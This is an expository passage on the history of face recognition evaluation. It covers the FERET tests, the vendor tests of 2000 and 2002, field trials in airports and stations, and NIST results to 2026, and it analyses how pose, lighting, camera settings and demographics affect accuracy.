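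From 1994, US government agencies ran tests that removed much of developers' freedom to choose how their systems were tested. Outside evaluators set one procedure for everybody and kept many of the pictures secret until the day of the test. In 1996 they added their own plain eigenface system as a baseline to show how much of a good score came from easy pictures.

### The FERET tests

The Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme began in September 1993 with money from the Defense Department's counterdrug programme. By July 1996 its photographers had taken 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people in 15 sessions. They reassembled the same equipment for each session, so the pictures varied somewhat between sessions. The programme released about a third of the sets of pictures to researchers and withheld the rest.

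*The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) notes that before FERET, many papers reported more than 95 per cent correct recognition on fewer than 50 people. It describes the third and largest FERET test, which most groups took in September 1996 and some in March 1997. An evaluator visited each group and watched it run its own program. The program had three days to score the similarity of each of 3,816 pictures to each of 3,323 frontal pictures drawn from the same set. The pictures had random names, and the program had to treat each one as if it showed a different person. Because every pair had a score, the evaluators could decide afterwards which pictures to count as the gallery and which as the probes.

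All training had to end before the test began. This ruled out the simplest form of Fisherfaces, which computes its directions from pictures of the people in the gallery. Researchers at the University of Maryland adapted the method to use pictures of other people. Some of the test pictures came from the part of the collection that researchers already had, so the test was not completely blind.

The main gallery held one frontal picture of each of 1,196 people, none wearing glasses. The evaluators scored four sets of frontal probes against all or part of it. The easiest set showed people on the same day with a different expression. The second was also taken that day, but with a different camera and different lighting. The third contained every picture from a later date, and the fourth only those taken at least a year after the gallery picture.

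Rizvi, Phillips and Moon (1998), in *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms*, give exact figures for verification. They report the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the system rejects the same share of honest claims as it accepts of false ones. For the version of the test that supplied the positions of the eyes, the rates in per cent were:

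| Probes | Number of probes | Eigenface baseline | Correlation baseline | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, new expression | 1,195 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Same day, new light and camera | 194 | 15 | 23 | 6 |
| Later date | 722 | 19 | 21 | 12 |
| At least a year later | 234 | 22 | 27 | 14 |

Changing the lighting and camera roughly doubled the error of the eigenface baseline. Performance fell less than in some of the laboratory tests, but these faces were all frontal and the evaluators had preprocessed the images to make the task easier. They aligned the eyes, masked out the hair and background, and applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each picture's grey values over a standard range. They computed eigenfaces from 500 faces, kept 200 of the eigenfaces, and compared faces by summing the absolute differences between their weights.

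Histogram equalisation, rather than PCA, may account for the eigenface baseline's whole lead over correlation in new light, 15 per cent against 23. The evaluators mention this step only for the eigenface system, and correlation did better on the same-day pictures.

The later-date results also look better as equal error rates than as identification rates. The system from the University of Southern California (USC) had an equal error rate of 14 per cent on these probes. At that threshold, if false matches were spread evenly, about 167 of the 1,195 other people in the gallery would be accepted as matches for each probe. The same group's system ranked the right person first 57 to 58 per cent of the time. The system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Turk and Pentland had developed eigenfaces, did so 39 per cent of the time in March 1995 and 51 per cent in September 1996.

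Old photographs and new lighting affected the systems differently, and a single ranking would have hidden these differences. Michigan State University's system had an equal error rate of 11 per cent with new lighting and a new camera, well below the average of 16 per cent, but its rate on pictures taken at least a year apart was 31 per cent, the highest of any system. MIT's newer system had an equal error rate of 4 per cent on same-day pictures and 26 per cent in new lighting, yet it was the best at identification among the systems tested in September 1996.

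The probe sets mix more conditions than their names suggest. Lighting and camera changed together, so the scores can't be used to separate their effects. The later pictures came from other sessions with reassembled equipment, so they may differ in lighting as well as in the age of the face. Phillips and colleagues also split the gallery into groups of about 200 people, in the order the pictures were taken. On later-date probes, the average identification rate was 24 per cent for the first group and 52 per cent for the fourth, although the average delay was about ten months for both. Something other than the delay must have made the first group harder, and differences between sessions are an obvious possible cause.

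### Turned heads and darkened pictures

The 1996 test included rotated probes, but the evaluators left them out of both reports. Independent results for rotation therefore come from the tests of August 1994 and March 1995. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) describes these tests, which were harder than the 1996 test in one respect, because the programs had to find the face and eyes themselves.

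In 1994 the gallery held frontal pictures of 317 people. Only 26 probes showed the head turned a quarter of the way towards profile, and 48 showed it turned halfway. MIT's system, which used eigenfaces, lost the most accuracy on these rotated probes. The USC system, which compared the output of Gabor filters at matching points on the face, still had a high recognition rate on quarter-turned heads but did considerably worse on half-turned ones. The pattern was much the same in 1995 with a gallery of 831 people.

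The order changed in a separate 1994 test that used a gallery of 80 turned faces. MIT did about as well as Rutgers University, and both did better than USC. With so few pictures, the reversal may be chance, but FaceIt's results on PIE also depended on the direction the gallery faces pointed, in addition to the size of the turn.

Some of the loss came from finding the face rather than from recognising it with eigenfaces. MIT entered two versions of its program in 1995. One passed on only the most likely position of each eye, the nose and the mouth, and the other passed on the three most likely positions of each. The second version did markedly better on quarter-turned heads but slightly worse on half-turned ones, where the far eye is partly hidden. Neither version performed well on rotated heads.

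In November 1995, Joseph Atick's laboratory at Rockefeller University also asked to take the test. Atick was a founder of Visionics, the company that sold FaceIt. The laboratory's program did significantly better than any other on quarter-turned heads, but the laboratory did not tell the evaluators how it worked, so the result can't show which part of the design helped.

The evaluators had expected rotation to be hard and decided to postpone it. They reasoned that two other problems should come first, because every application would need to recognise people on different days and many users wanted galleries of over 10,000 people. The programme's later reports therefore cover time and gallery size much more than pose.

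The same two tests contained probes misleadingly labelled as changes of illumination. The evaluators made them by darkening 40 frontal pictures on a computer to about 60 and 40 per cent of their original brightness. MIT's system showed almost no loss in 1995, which is unsurprising because it adjusted every picture to a standard average brightness and contrast before comparing it. Darkening a picture this way keeps the bright side of the face brighter than the dark side, whereas moving the lamp, which the evaluators did not do, can reverse the two.

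The later test also included MIT's March 1995 system, so we can compare the two kinds of probe. The system's equal error rate was 25 per cent with a real change of lighting and camera, against 5 per cent on ordinary same-day pictures. Results from the darkened probes alone would have suggested that lighting hardly affected the system.

In another set of altered pictures, the evaluators reversed light and dark on people's clothes to check whether the programs were relying on clothing. None of the systems tested in 1995 did much worse. This suggests that clothing was not giving them a shortcut like the outline of the head, which helped Fisherfaces at Yale.

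### How hard the published tests were

A common baseline also makes it possible to measure how difficult other researchers' test pictures were. Phillips and Newton (2001) did this for the published literature in *Meta-Analysis of Face Recognition Algorithms*. They found 47 papers that gave identification rates for frontal faces from FERET or from ORL, a small collection made at the Olivetti Research Laboratory in Cambridge. After removing repeated and unclear results, they kept 24 papers with 68 scores.

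Forty of the scores belonged to new methods, and 29 of those had error rates of 10 per cent or less. On the face of it the problem was nearly solved. For 33 of the new methods the papers also gave a score for an older method on the same pictures, usually eigenfaces or correlation. Phillips and Newton sorted the results by how well this baseline had done:

| Error of the baseline | New methods | Median error of the new methods |
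|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 24 | 5% |
| Above 20% | 9 | 31% |
| No baseline given | 7 | 3.4% |

The new methods did well mostly on pictures that the older eigenface method also handled well. On FERET's same-day pictures, the eigenface baseline had an error rate below 20 per cent in each of 100 random galleries of 200 people, and the better systems were mostly below 10 per cent. Phillips and Newton concluded that most published experiments were about as hard as this set, which they considered too easy to be of practical interest. Even the best systems misidentified between 40 and 45 per cent of FERET's later-date pictures.

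The seven methods without a baseline had the lowest median error and included the best score, 0.8 per cent. Without a baseline, there is no way to tell whether their pictures were even easier or the methods were better.

The ORL test had become too easy. Eigenfaces had an error rate of 10.5 per cent on it, and seven of ten newer methods had 5 per cent or less. Differences that small are weak evidence of which method would do better on difficult pictures. Phillips and Newton also used the same baseline score in all ten ORL comparisons, so the 33 comparisons are less independent than they look.

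Only half of the 24 papers clearly stated how many pictures and people were in the training set, gallery and probe set. This matters for eigenfaces in particular because recognition is usually better when the training pictures and the gallery are the same, as they were in Turk and Pentland's experiments.

The meta-analysis covers only frontal faces, so it doesn't show how difficult the published tests of head rotation were. It also leaves out results on other collections, including the Harvard pictures of five people under a moving lamp, on which recognition with four eigenfaces had error rates far above 20 per cent. By Phillips and Newton's measure, the Harvard pictures were a harder test than most in the literature.

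### Commercial products in 2000 and 2002

By 2000 dozens of face recognition products were on sale, and several agencies wanted to know what they could do. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001), in *Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000*, complain that vendors and customers quoted outstanding performance figures that are "virtually useless" without details of the test behind them. They gave each company 13,872 pictures and 72 hours to compare every picture with every other, which required over 192 million comparisons. Of the five companies that took part, only C-VIS, Lau Technologies and Visionics finished. Their individual scores were based only on pictures newer than the FERET tests, because developers had had years to adjust their programs to FERET.

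The products handled heads turned up to about 25 degrees but did much worse beyond 40. This is roughly consistent with FaceIt's scores on PIE, which were already lower at about 31 degrees. Changes in indoor lighting reduced accuracy to a limited extent, while matching outdoor pictures to an indoor gallery reduced it much more.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes a larger test that ten companies took two years later. Its main part used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 Mexican applicants for US visas. On comparable indoor pictures, error rates had halved since 2000. The best system put the right person first 85 per cent of the time in a gallery of 800 people and 73 per cent in the full gallery, losing two or three percentage points each time the gallery doubled in size.

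The photographs in the main part of the 2002 test, the largest of its time, were nearly ideal for an appearance-based method. The faces were within 10 degrees of frontal, mostly had neutral expressions, and appeared against a plain background. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal from them about the effect of gallery size, but almost nothing about the effect of pose. A smaller part of the test covered turned heads and outdoor pictures, many of them with direct sunlight from one side.

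American City & County's *Face Recognition Gets Lift, U.S. Says* reports that the systems could confirm a person's identity 90 per cent of the time with an error rate of 1 per cent, and that results were twice as dependable indoors as outdoors. "Twice as dependable" is closer to the truth if it means twice the successes rather than half the errors. When the best system wrongly accepted 1 per cent of false claims, it accepted only about half of the honest ones outdoors, and it wrongly rejected honest claims about five times as often outdoors as indoors.

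Indoor recognition kept improving. For frontal pictures in consistent, studio-like light, Phillips, Grother and Micheals reported error rates below 1 per cent in government tests in 2006 and 2010, with one false identity claim in a thousand accepted. As companies' indoor scores rose, buyers had more reason to ask where the test pictures came from.

The 2002 test included something close to an experiment on turned heads. Blanz's morphable model made frontal pictures from photographs of turned heads, and these pictures helped nine of ten commercial systems. Phillips and colleagues found that the improvement could be significant. The heads in the published examples face about 45 degrees to the left or right, or about 30 degrees up or down. Since the frontal pictures were made from the same photographs, the systems' earlier failures were at least partly due to the view rather than a lack of information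 about the person.

The comparison doesn't isolate pose perfectly, because the model's standard portrait also removes differences in hair and background. The evaluators also ran frontal photographs through the model to check for such side effects.

### Light or camera?

Contrary to the usual interpretation, Gross and colleagues attributed most of the performance loss in the outdoor results from 2000 to the camera settings, which had changed along with the light. In their own tests on PIE, FaceIt had handled flashes from many directions well, and they saw no reason why daylight should be so much harder.

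A camera adjusts to a bright scene by letting in less light or amplifying the signal less. In the simplest case, this multiplies every pixel by the same number. The left-lit picture of person A in the two-pixel example, (9, 3), becomes (6, 2) at two-thirds of the exposure, and rescaling the brightness restores it exactly. At one and a half times the exposure it should become (13.5, 4.5), but a camera that cannot record values above 10 gives (10, 4.5). The left cheek is then about 2.2 times as bright as the right instead of three times, and rescaling cannot restore the original ratio. Moving the lamp to the other side is a different kind of change, because it reverses which cheek is brighter and gives (3, 9).

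To separate the two causes, an evaluator would need to photograph the same people on the same day in at least three sets. In the first, the light changes while the camera's exposure, amplification and colour settings stay locked. In the second, the settings change while the light stays the same. In the third, both change, as they do outdoors. If Gross and colleagues were right, changing the settings alone would produce most of the errors found in the third set. If the direction of the light were the main cause, changing the light alone would produce most of them.

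The 2000 test did something similar for distance. In some experiments, the gallery held posed pictures from a digital camera, and the probes came from a camcorder filming the same people in a hallway. In others, Blackburn and colleagues took the gallery from the camcorder footage too, so both sets came from the same camera. They could compare indoor and outdoor footage in the same way, but only by taking the gallery and probes from the same kind of place. That would show whether outdoor pictures match one another, but not why they fail to match indoor ones.

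FERET offers some indirect evidence. Digitally darkening the probe images, which imitates one effect of a camera setting, barely affected the performance of MIT's 1995 system. The system made far more errors on the set where both the camera and the lighting had changed, so darkness alone doesn't explain those errors. But digital darkening doesn't reproduce overexposed skin, noise or a different lens, so the camera might still have contributed.

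The evidence is clearer for plain PCA, where the direction of the light was enough to cause serious errors. In the dark room at Carnegie Mellon, the PCA system misidentified 39 per cent of faces with the same cameras throughout, and eigenface errors on the Harvard pictures rose as the lamp moved outwards. Gross and colleagues disputed whether the direction of the light still caused serious errors in the better commercial products, and the vendor tests did not settle the question.

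Knowing whether exposure or the way light falls on a face caused the poor outdoor score would matter most to someone repairing a system, because controlling exposure better takes much less work than modeling how light falls on a face. Someone buying a camera for an outdoor entrance would get both changes together, so the outdoor score is the relevant one either way.

### Trials in public places

In the evaluations, the companies' programs had days to process still pictures of people who had agreed to pose. In a station or an airport, people walk past without looking at the camera, and nearly all of them are not in the system's database. The first well-known trials in the United States used FaceIt and a product from Viisage. Both descended from PCA, FaceIt through local feature analysis, a method from Atick's laboratory, and Viisage's product through eigenface technology licensed from MIT.

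Police in Tampa, Florida, connected FaceIt to street cameras in the Ybor City nightlife district in 2001 and stopped using it in 2003 without having made an arrest through it. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the cameras, so the lack of arrests doesn't show whether FaceIt could recognise faces, although people often cite it as proof that the system couldn't.

Palm Beach International Airport tested FaceIt in 2002 with 15 employees, whose pictures were among 250 in the gallery. Over four weeks the system recognised them on 455 of 958 occasions, or 47 per cent, and raised two or three false alarms an hour, according to airport figures that the American Civil Liberties Union published that year. The airport reported that recognition fell substantially when people faced 15 to 30 degrees away from the camera. It also reported problems with head movement and glare on glasses, and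 said the system needed strong directed light.

The testers named pose and lighting among the causes of the 47 per cent identification rate in the trial, but did not measure how much each contributed. On the PIE database, FaceIt had identified 62 to 75 per cent of faces turned 31 or 32 degrees, with everyone sitting still in good light. A turn of that size would not by itself lower the rate to 47 per cent, so several difficulties probably combined.

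In the same year, products from Visionics and Viisage were tested on about 40 employee volunteers at Logan Airport in Boston. They detected the volunteers 153 times and missed them 96 times, a hit rate of 61 per cent. Without a breakdown by lighting or head position, the misses can't be attributed to either.

The clearest field evidence on lighting comes from a trial at the main railway station in Mainz, Germany, which some 23,000 people passed through each day. From October 2006 to January 2007, the Federal Criminal Police Office tested whether three commercial systems could pick out 200 volunteer commuters from the crowd. The police reported hit rates of up to 60 per cent in daylight and 10 to 20 per cent in the dark. The volunteers, cameras and reference photographs were the same by day and by night, so old photographs or an unlucky choice of volunteers cannot explain the drop.

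Low light is a different problem from a change in the light's direction, however. In low light, a camera produces noisy pictures and blurs people who are walking. The Mainz result shows that these systems depended on good lighting, but not that they failed for the same reason as eigenfaces at Harvard. We also can't assume that all three systems were derived from PCA.

The police set the systems to raise a false alarm for about one passer-by in a thousand, which at Mainz comes to

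23,000 × 0.001 = 23

false alarms a day. Suppose that one wanted person passed each day and that the system recognised 60 per cent of them. It would then raise 0.6 correct alarms a day, so about one alarm in 39 would be right. Even with a perfect hit rate, only one in 24 would be. The rarity of the people sought causes this problem, and better handling of pose and light would cure it only if it also allowed a much lower rate of false alarms. A stricter threshold alone would reduce the false alarms at the cost of more misses.

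Photographs on police watch lists may be years old, a difficulty that the trials at these sites largely avoided by using volunteers. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) quotes Phillips as saying that the best systems two years earlier were about 98 per cent accurate on pictures taken within minutes of each other and 65 per cent accurate on pictures taken 18 months apart. Developers did not know why accuracy fell with time.

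## How current face recognition handles pose and lighting

Current systems recognise most of the turned and unevenly lit faces that eigenfaces could not. In October 2026 the best program in the standard US government test wrongly rejected about one matching pair in 400 when the two faces pointed at least 45 degrees apart. Recognition remains unreliable when the face is at a steep angle and the picture is poor. The progress came from deep neural networks, which process an image through many layers of calculation, tuned using labelled examples.

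### Training on many pictures of each person

Taigman, Yang and colleagues at Facebook reported an early success in *DeepFace* (2014). They trained a network on about 4.4 million photographs of some 4,000 people. It scored 97.35 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs in which a program has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The lighting and expressions vary freely, but the collectors found the faces with a detector for frontal views, so the score is little evidence of how well the network handles profiles.

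Like Fisherfaces, DeepFace learned from pictures labelled by person. Such a network learns how light and rotation change faces in general and applies this to people who were not in its training pictures, so the gallery can still hold one picture per person. Moses and colleagues had proposed much the same explanation for how their observers recognised a stranger from a single photograph. A network can also compute curved functions of the pixels, whereas eigenfaces and Fisherfaces only compute weighted sums. This matters for pose because the pictures of a turning head do not fit in a flat space with few dimensions.

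Schroff and colleagues (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network with an objective that applies directly to within-person variation. Take a picture a, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. If f(a) is the list of numbers that the network computes from a, the penalty for these three pictures is

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α).

The penalty is zero only if the two pictures of one person are at least α closer together than the pictures of different people. Training computes this penalty for a very large number of triples and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

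In the two-pixel example, let a be the left-lit picture of A, (9, 3), p the right-lit picture of A, (3, 9), and n the left-lit picture of B, (7, 1). With raw pixels, the squared distance from a is 72 to p and 8 to n, so with a margin of 1 the penalty is 72 − 8 + 1 = 65. If the network instead adds the two pixels and divides by √2, both pictures of A give 8.49 and the picture of B gives 5.66. The squared distance from a is now 0 to p and 8 to n, so the penalty is zero.

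Face recognition still compares lists of numbers, as it did in 1991, though these are now usually called templates or embeddings. As with Fisherfaces, training removes only variation that appears in the training pictures. If those pictures include no profiles, nothing in the training teaches the network to place a person's profile near their frontal view.

### Frontal and turned faces in the NIST tests

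The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), the successor to FERET and the early vendor tests. Developers submit finished programs, and NIST runs them on photographs it does not release. For verification, NIST sets a threshold that fixes the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the program wrongly accepts. It then measures the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons of the same person that the program wrongly rejects.

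The results below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary of NIST's tables as of 19 October 2026 by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies. The last two columns give the false non-match rates of the best program and the median developer.

| Pictures compared | False matches allowed | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots with each other | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
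| Visa photographs with border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, at least 45° apart in yaw | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photographs with each other | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photographs with kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

A large difference in yaw, or rotation to the left or right, raises the best error rate from 0.14 to 0.24 per cent, a small loss by the standards of the 1990s. When Blanz and Vetter tested their morphable model on FERET, it rejected 12 per cent of matching pairs while accepting one in a hundred non-matching pairs. The median developer's algorithm now rejects under 4 per cent of matching pairs while accepting only one in a million non-matching pairs. The comparison is rough because the tests used different pictures, but the gap is too wide for the pictures to explain all of it.

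The median error is about five times as high on turned faces as on visa and border photographs in general. A good frontal score therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on turned faces. Neurotechnology's program comes close to the best on the ordinary visa and border comparison, with an error of 0.19 per cent, but its error rises to 0.96 per cent on faces turned 45 degrees or more. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a new program from ROC ranked fourth on mugshots and fourteenth on turned faces in March 2026.

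Searching a large gallery is a harder test than comparing two pictures. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, told a NIST conference that several programs now put the right person first about 95 per cent of the time when they search 1.6 million frontal pictures with a profile. Klare works for ROC, so he has an interest in the results. Even so, this is a large improvement on FaceIt, which found 3 per cent of people at 62 degrees and beyond in a gallery of 68. The profiles were mugshots taken under controlled conditions, and Klare calls this a constrained use.

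The 95 per cent figure also involves no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* found in 2019 that programs often ranked the right person first with a score too weak to pass a threshold, just as Turk and Pentland's system did when the light moved. An investigator looking through a list of candidates can use such a match, but an automatic gate can't. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* reports that in 2020, profile searches still missed 39 per cent of people when the threshold allowed false alarms in one search in a thousand. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress from 2020 to 2025.

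Error rates for frontal searches were already very low in 2023. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* (2023) reports a best miss rate of 0.12 per cent in a gallery of 12 million people, with false alarms in 0.3 per cent of searches. The leading companies have kept improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it placed first in most scenarios of the August 2026 round and made more than 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border pictures than its 2025 entry.

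### The same recordings, nine years apart

Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, ran programs from 2024 on video recordings that NIST had already used in 2015, which makes progress easier to judge. Most of the galleries held still photographs, and the people in the recordings were moving. The table shows the share of people that the best program of each year missed.

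| Recording | People in the gallery | Missed, 2015 | Missed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

Each row compares the two years at the same number of false alarms, but that number ranges from one at the boarding gate to 200 in the sports arena, so the rows are only roughly comparable with each other. Video journalism still stands out because the best program missed one person in five, despite a small gallery and a fairly lenient threshold. Hom and colleagues attribute this to the steep side views typical of celebrity footage and to gallery pictures taken under uncontrolled conditions. Turk and Pentland's system was helped by a uniform gallery of frontal pictures, which this test lacked.

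### Where recognition still fails

Patrick Grother, who runs these evaluations, describes a "capture envelope" within which users can expect face recognition to work (*Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*, 2026). It allows up to 5 degrees of yaw, 5 degrees of pitch and 8 degrees of sideways tilt, and sets limits on lighting, blur, resolution and other defects. These limits are cautious, and programs often succeed far outside them.

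He demonstrated this on himself by putting a 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with other photographs of his face. With programs from about 2023, the photographs that returned the portrait in first place with a high score included one at 60 degrees of yaw. By 2026 they included a full profile, one at 55 degrees of pitch and one with a shadow across the face. A few photographs still failed. With one, no program ranked the portrait among the first 50 candidates, and with another, only one program found it, in fifteenth place. One man's photographs can show that a match at 90 degrees is possible, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

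Kiosk cameras work without an operator. The people cooperate, but many of their faces point well downwards, some faces are partly outside the frame, and some pictures have strangers in the background. On these pictures, the best program rejects 3.34 per cent of matching pairs, about twelve times the best rate on border photographs alone, even though the threshold is ten times more lenient. The downward tilt is an obvious possible cause, but NIST's categories do not separate its effect from those of the cropping and the missing operator.

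Grother shows that in current systems, false non-matches and false matches both increase with yaw, as the head turns to the side. With one fixed threshold, a side view is therefore less likely to match the right person and more likely to match a stranger. A plausible reason is that a profile hides half of the face, which leaves the network less information for telling people apart. If an operator sets the threshold using frontal photographs, a camera in a corner will produce more false alarms than expected.

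Very small images can also produce false matches. In one of Grother's examples, a face of only 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score when compared with a different person. Eigenface systems crudely checked for strange inputs by measuring their distance from face space. Grother advises operators to keep anomalous pictures out of the network.

Images taken from a distance suffer from blur and air turbulence as well as low resolution. Hom and colleagues tested recognition of cooperative subjects photographed with a long lens, using a gallery of 48,000 and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Recognition was possible at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence, but fell off significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Long-range cameras are often mounted on poles or drones, so they also capture faces from steeply above.

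There is much less evidence on lighting alone. NIST defines its verification categories by image source, age difference and yaw, so none of them isolates lighting. The border photographs include faces left dark by a strong light behind them. The best program wrongly rejects only 0.28 per cent of pairs from that set, but it is not clear how many of the pairs have this problem. Finding the point at which current programs fail would require something like the Harvard or PIE pictures, with a lamp that moves or dims in steps while the head stays still. Ordinary variation in indoor light has become a minor problem for the best programs, but we know much less about how they handle faces in near darkness.

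### Skin tone, exposure and the algorithm

Poor light could affect people with darker skin more because the camera may lose more detail from their faces before recognition begins. In the Lambertian formula, brightness is proportional to albedo. Suppose a window behind two people makes the camera shorten its exposure, so that one face has a grey value of 120 and a darker one has a value of 30. A fold of skin that reflects 20 per cent less light towards the camera differs from the surrounding skin by 24 grey levels on the first face and by 6 on the second. Camera noise of three or four levels would hide much of the detail on the darker face, and brightening the picture afterwards would amplify the noise along with the detail.

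In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) came close to measuring how much the camera contributes to demographic differences in face recognition. Eleven commercial systems photographed the same 363 volunteers, and a single program then compared the pictures. Similarity scores between pictures of the same person were lower for people with darker skin. The size of this effect varied between camera systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one.

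Since the program was the same throughout, the variation must have come from how the systems took the pictures. The program may still have contributed, because one trained on more underexposed dark faces might have worked better with the weaker cameras. The experiment also used 2018 equipment and measured similarity scores, which do not translate directly into the number of people turned away.

False matches follow a different pattern. Grother reports how often one Innovatrics program wrongly matched photographs of different men aged 20 to 35, taken from official applications. At one fixed threshold, it did so in about one in 24,000 comparisons between men born in Poland, one in 1,550 between men born in Ghana, and one in 1,600 between men born in Vietnam. If underexposure of dark skin caused the higher rates, the Vietnamese rate should be well below the Ghanaian one. The two are nearly equal,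 so a better camera would probably not fix the problem. The program seems to distinguish faces less well in some populations than in others, perhaps because its training pictures included fewer people from the populations where it does worse.

Camera placement can also cause differences in error rates between groups that seem to come from the algorithm. NIST pointed out in a 2019 annex that pitch, the up-or-down angle of the face, affects most programs and that many cameras are not adjusted to each person's height. A group that is shorter on average will then look up at the camera more steeply and may have more errors. To measure the effect of skin tone, researchers have to control for this angle as well as the exposure.

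### Data, training objective or better pictures

The improvement since the 1990s has three possible sources. Developers have more varied photographs to train on and better training objectives, and the cameras and checks at the point of capture produce better pictures.

Better capture cannot explain the video results, because both tests used the same recordings from 2015. It also cannot explain Grother's example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which two programs from 2014 failed to match and two from 2024 and 2025 matched strongly. In the video test, though, a program may pick the clearest frames, so part of the gain could come from better selection of frames rather than better recognition of poor ones.

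The way portraits are taken explains part of their very low error rates. NIST (2020) described its main collection as 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled photographs, and a police officer or a visa office can ask for another picture if the first is bad. Cleaning the test set also lowers the measured error. When NIST (2021) removed stray profile views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts from its frontal set, every program's miss rate fell, even though the programs were the same.

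Quality checks that reject bad pictures can improve an error rate without making the recogniser any better. Suppose a program fails on 30 of 1,000 pictures, and a check discards 50 pictures that include 25 of the failures. The error rate drops from 3 per cent to 5 in 950, or about 0.5 per cent, but 50 people have to be photographed again. That is worthwhile at a passport desk but impossible with footage from a street camera. Klare asks whether benchmarks should remove pictures on which every leading program fails, or give developers credit for flagging them. The second option seems better, provided that developers report the share of rejected pictures next to the error rate, as Turk and Pentland did.

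NIST's evaluations can't separate the effects of training data from those of the training objective, because NIST receives the programs as sealed software and does not report how they work. Evidence on that question comes from researchers who trained their own networks and changed one thing at a time.

Schroff and colleagues varied only the amount of training data. With 2.6 million pictures, a small version of their network accepted 76 per cent of matching pairs while wrongly accepting one non-matching pair in a thousand. The share of matching pairs accepted rose to 85 per cent with 26 million pictures but only to 86 per cent with 260 million, so more data evidently helped a great deal up to a point. A larger random sample also contains more angles and kinds of light, so the experiment did not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

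In *ArcFace* (2019), Deng and colleagues introduced a training objective that groups each person's pictures more tightly. They trained the same network on the same half a million photographs with different objectives, then tested it on pairs of frontal and profile pictures. The error rate was about 5.6 per cent with an ordinary classification objective and about 4.4 per cent with theirs, a reduction of about a fifth. Using a deeper network and roughly ten times as many photographs brought the error below 2 per cent, removing more than half of the remaining errors.

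Recent progress has also been uneven, which is evidence against a single general cause. Klare compared the ten best programs less than three years old with the ten best older ones. Errors on mugshots had hardly changed, errors on kiosk pictures had fallen by a factor of about 1.3, and errors on faces turned by more than 45 degrees had fallen by a factor of over three. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reports the same contrast between two versions of one company's program. The new version made 6.9 per cent fewer errors on kiosk pictures and 66.6 per cent fewer in profile searches. A network can learn to use profiles from enough examples because a profile shows one whole side of the face, but training cannot restore a chin that the kiosk camera cut off.

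Even on turned faces, the best error rate may have stopped improving. NIST added the 45-degree category in February 2023, and by that June the leading program had a false non-match rate of 0.25 per cent. (Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST's new high-angle dataset* (2023) gives 0.0025 per cent, which is apparently the fraction mislabelled as a percentage.) More than three years later, the best rate is 0.24 per cent. If the category still uses the same pictures, most of the recent gains at this angle have come from other developers catching up.

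## What the failure teaches about testing learned systems

The eigenface method would have looked almost finished if it had been tested only on frontal faces in steady light. The score would have been correct for those pictures, but a buyer could have learned very little from it about how well the method works when somebody turns their head. The history of face recognition suggests several rules for tests that avoid such surprises. Researchers in object recognition and robotics have since run experiments relevant to these rules on systems quite unlike eigenfaces.

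### One system, two scores

With a frontal gallery, Gross and colleagues measured an average identification rate for FaceIt of 93 per cent from the four cameras nearest the frontal one and 6 per cent from the six farthest. (The cameras at 31 and 32 degrees belong to neither group, and this example leaves them out.) If w is the share of test pictures that come from the near cameras, the overall rate is

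R = 0.93w + 0.06(1 − w).

The same system scores 89 per cent on a test in which 95 per cent of the views are near, and 50 per cent on a test in which only half are.

A rival system that identifies 80 per cent of faces from every camera would lose the first test by 89 to 80 and win the second by 80 to 50. It would win any test in which near views make up less than about 85 per cent of the pictures, so the mix of pictures may decide which system wins. If the evaluator reports the two rates separately, buyers can work out the average for their own cameras.

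A test also needs enough pictures of the rare condition. If 95 per cent of 1,000 test pictures are near views, only 50 are far views, and FaceIt would get about three of those right. A competitor that got six right might be ahead only by chance.

Robot tests have the same problem. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took a standard set of simulated tasks called LIBERO and varied seven factors, including camera position and lighting. According to *DIVA* (2026), 1,599 of the resulting 10,030 tasks have a changed camera view and 1,142 have changed lighting.

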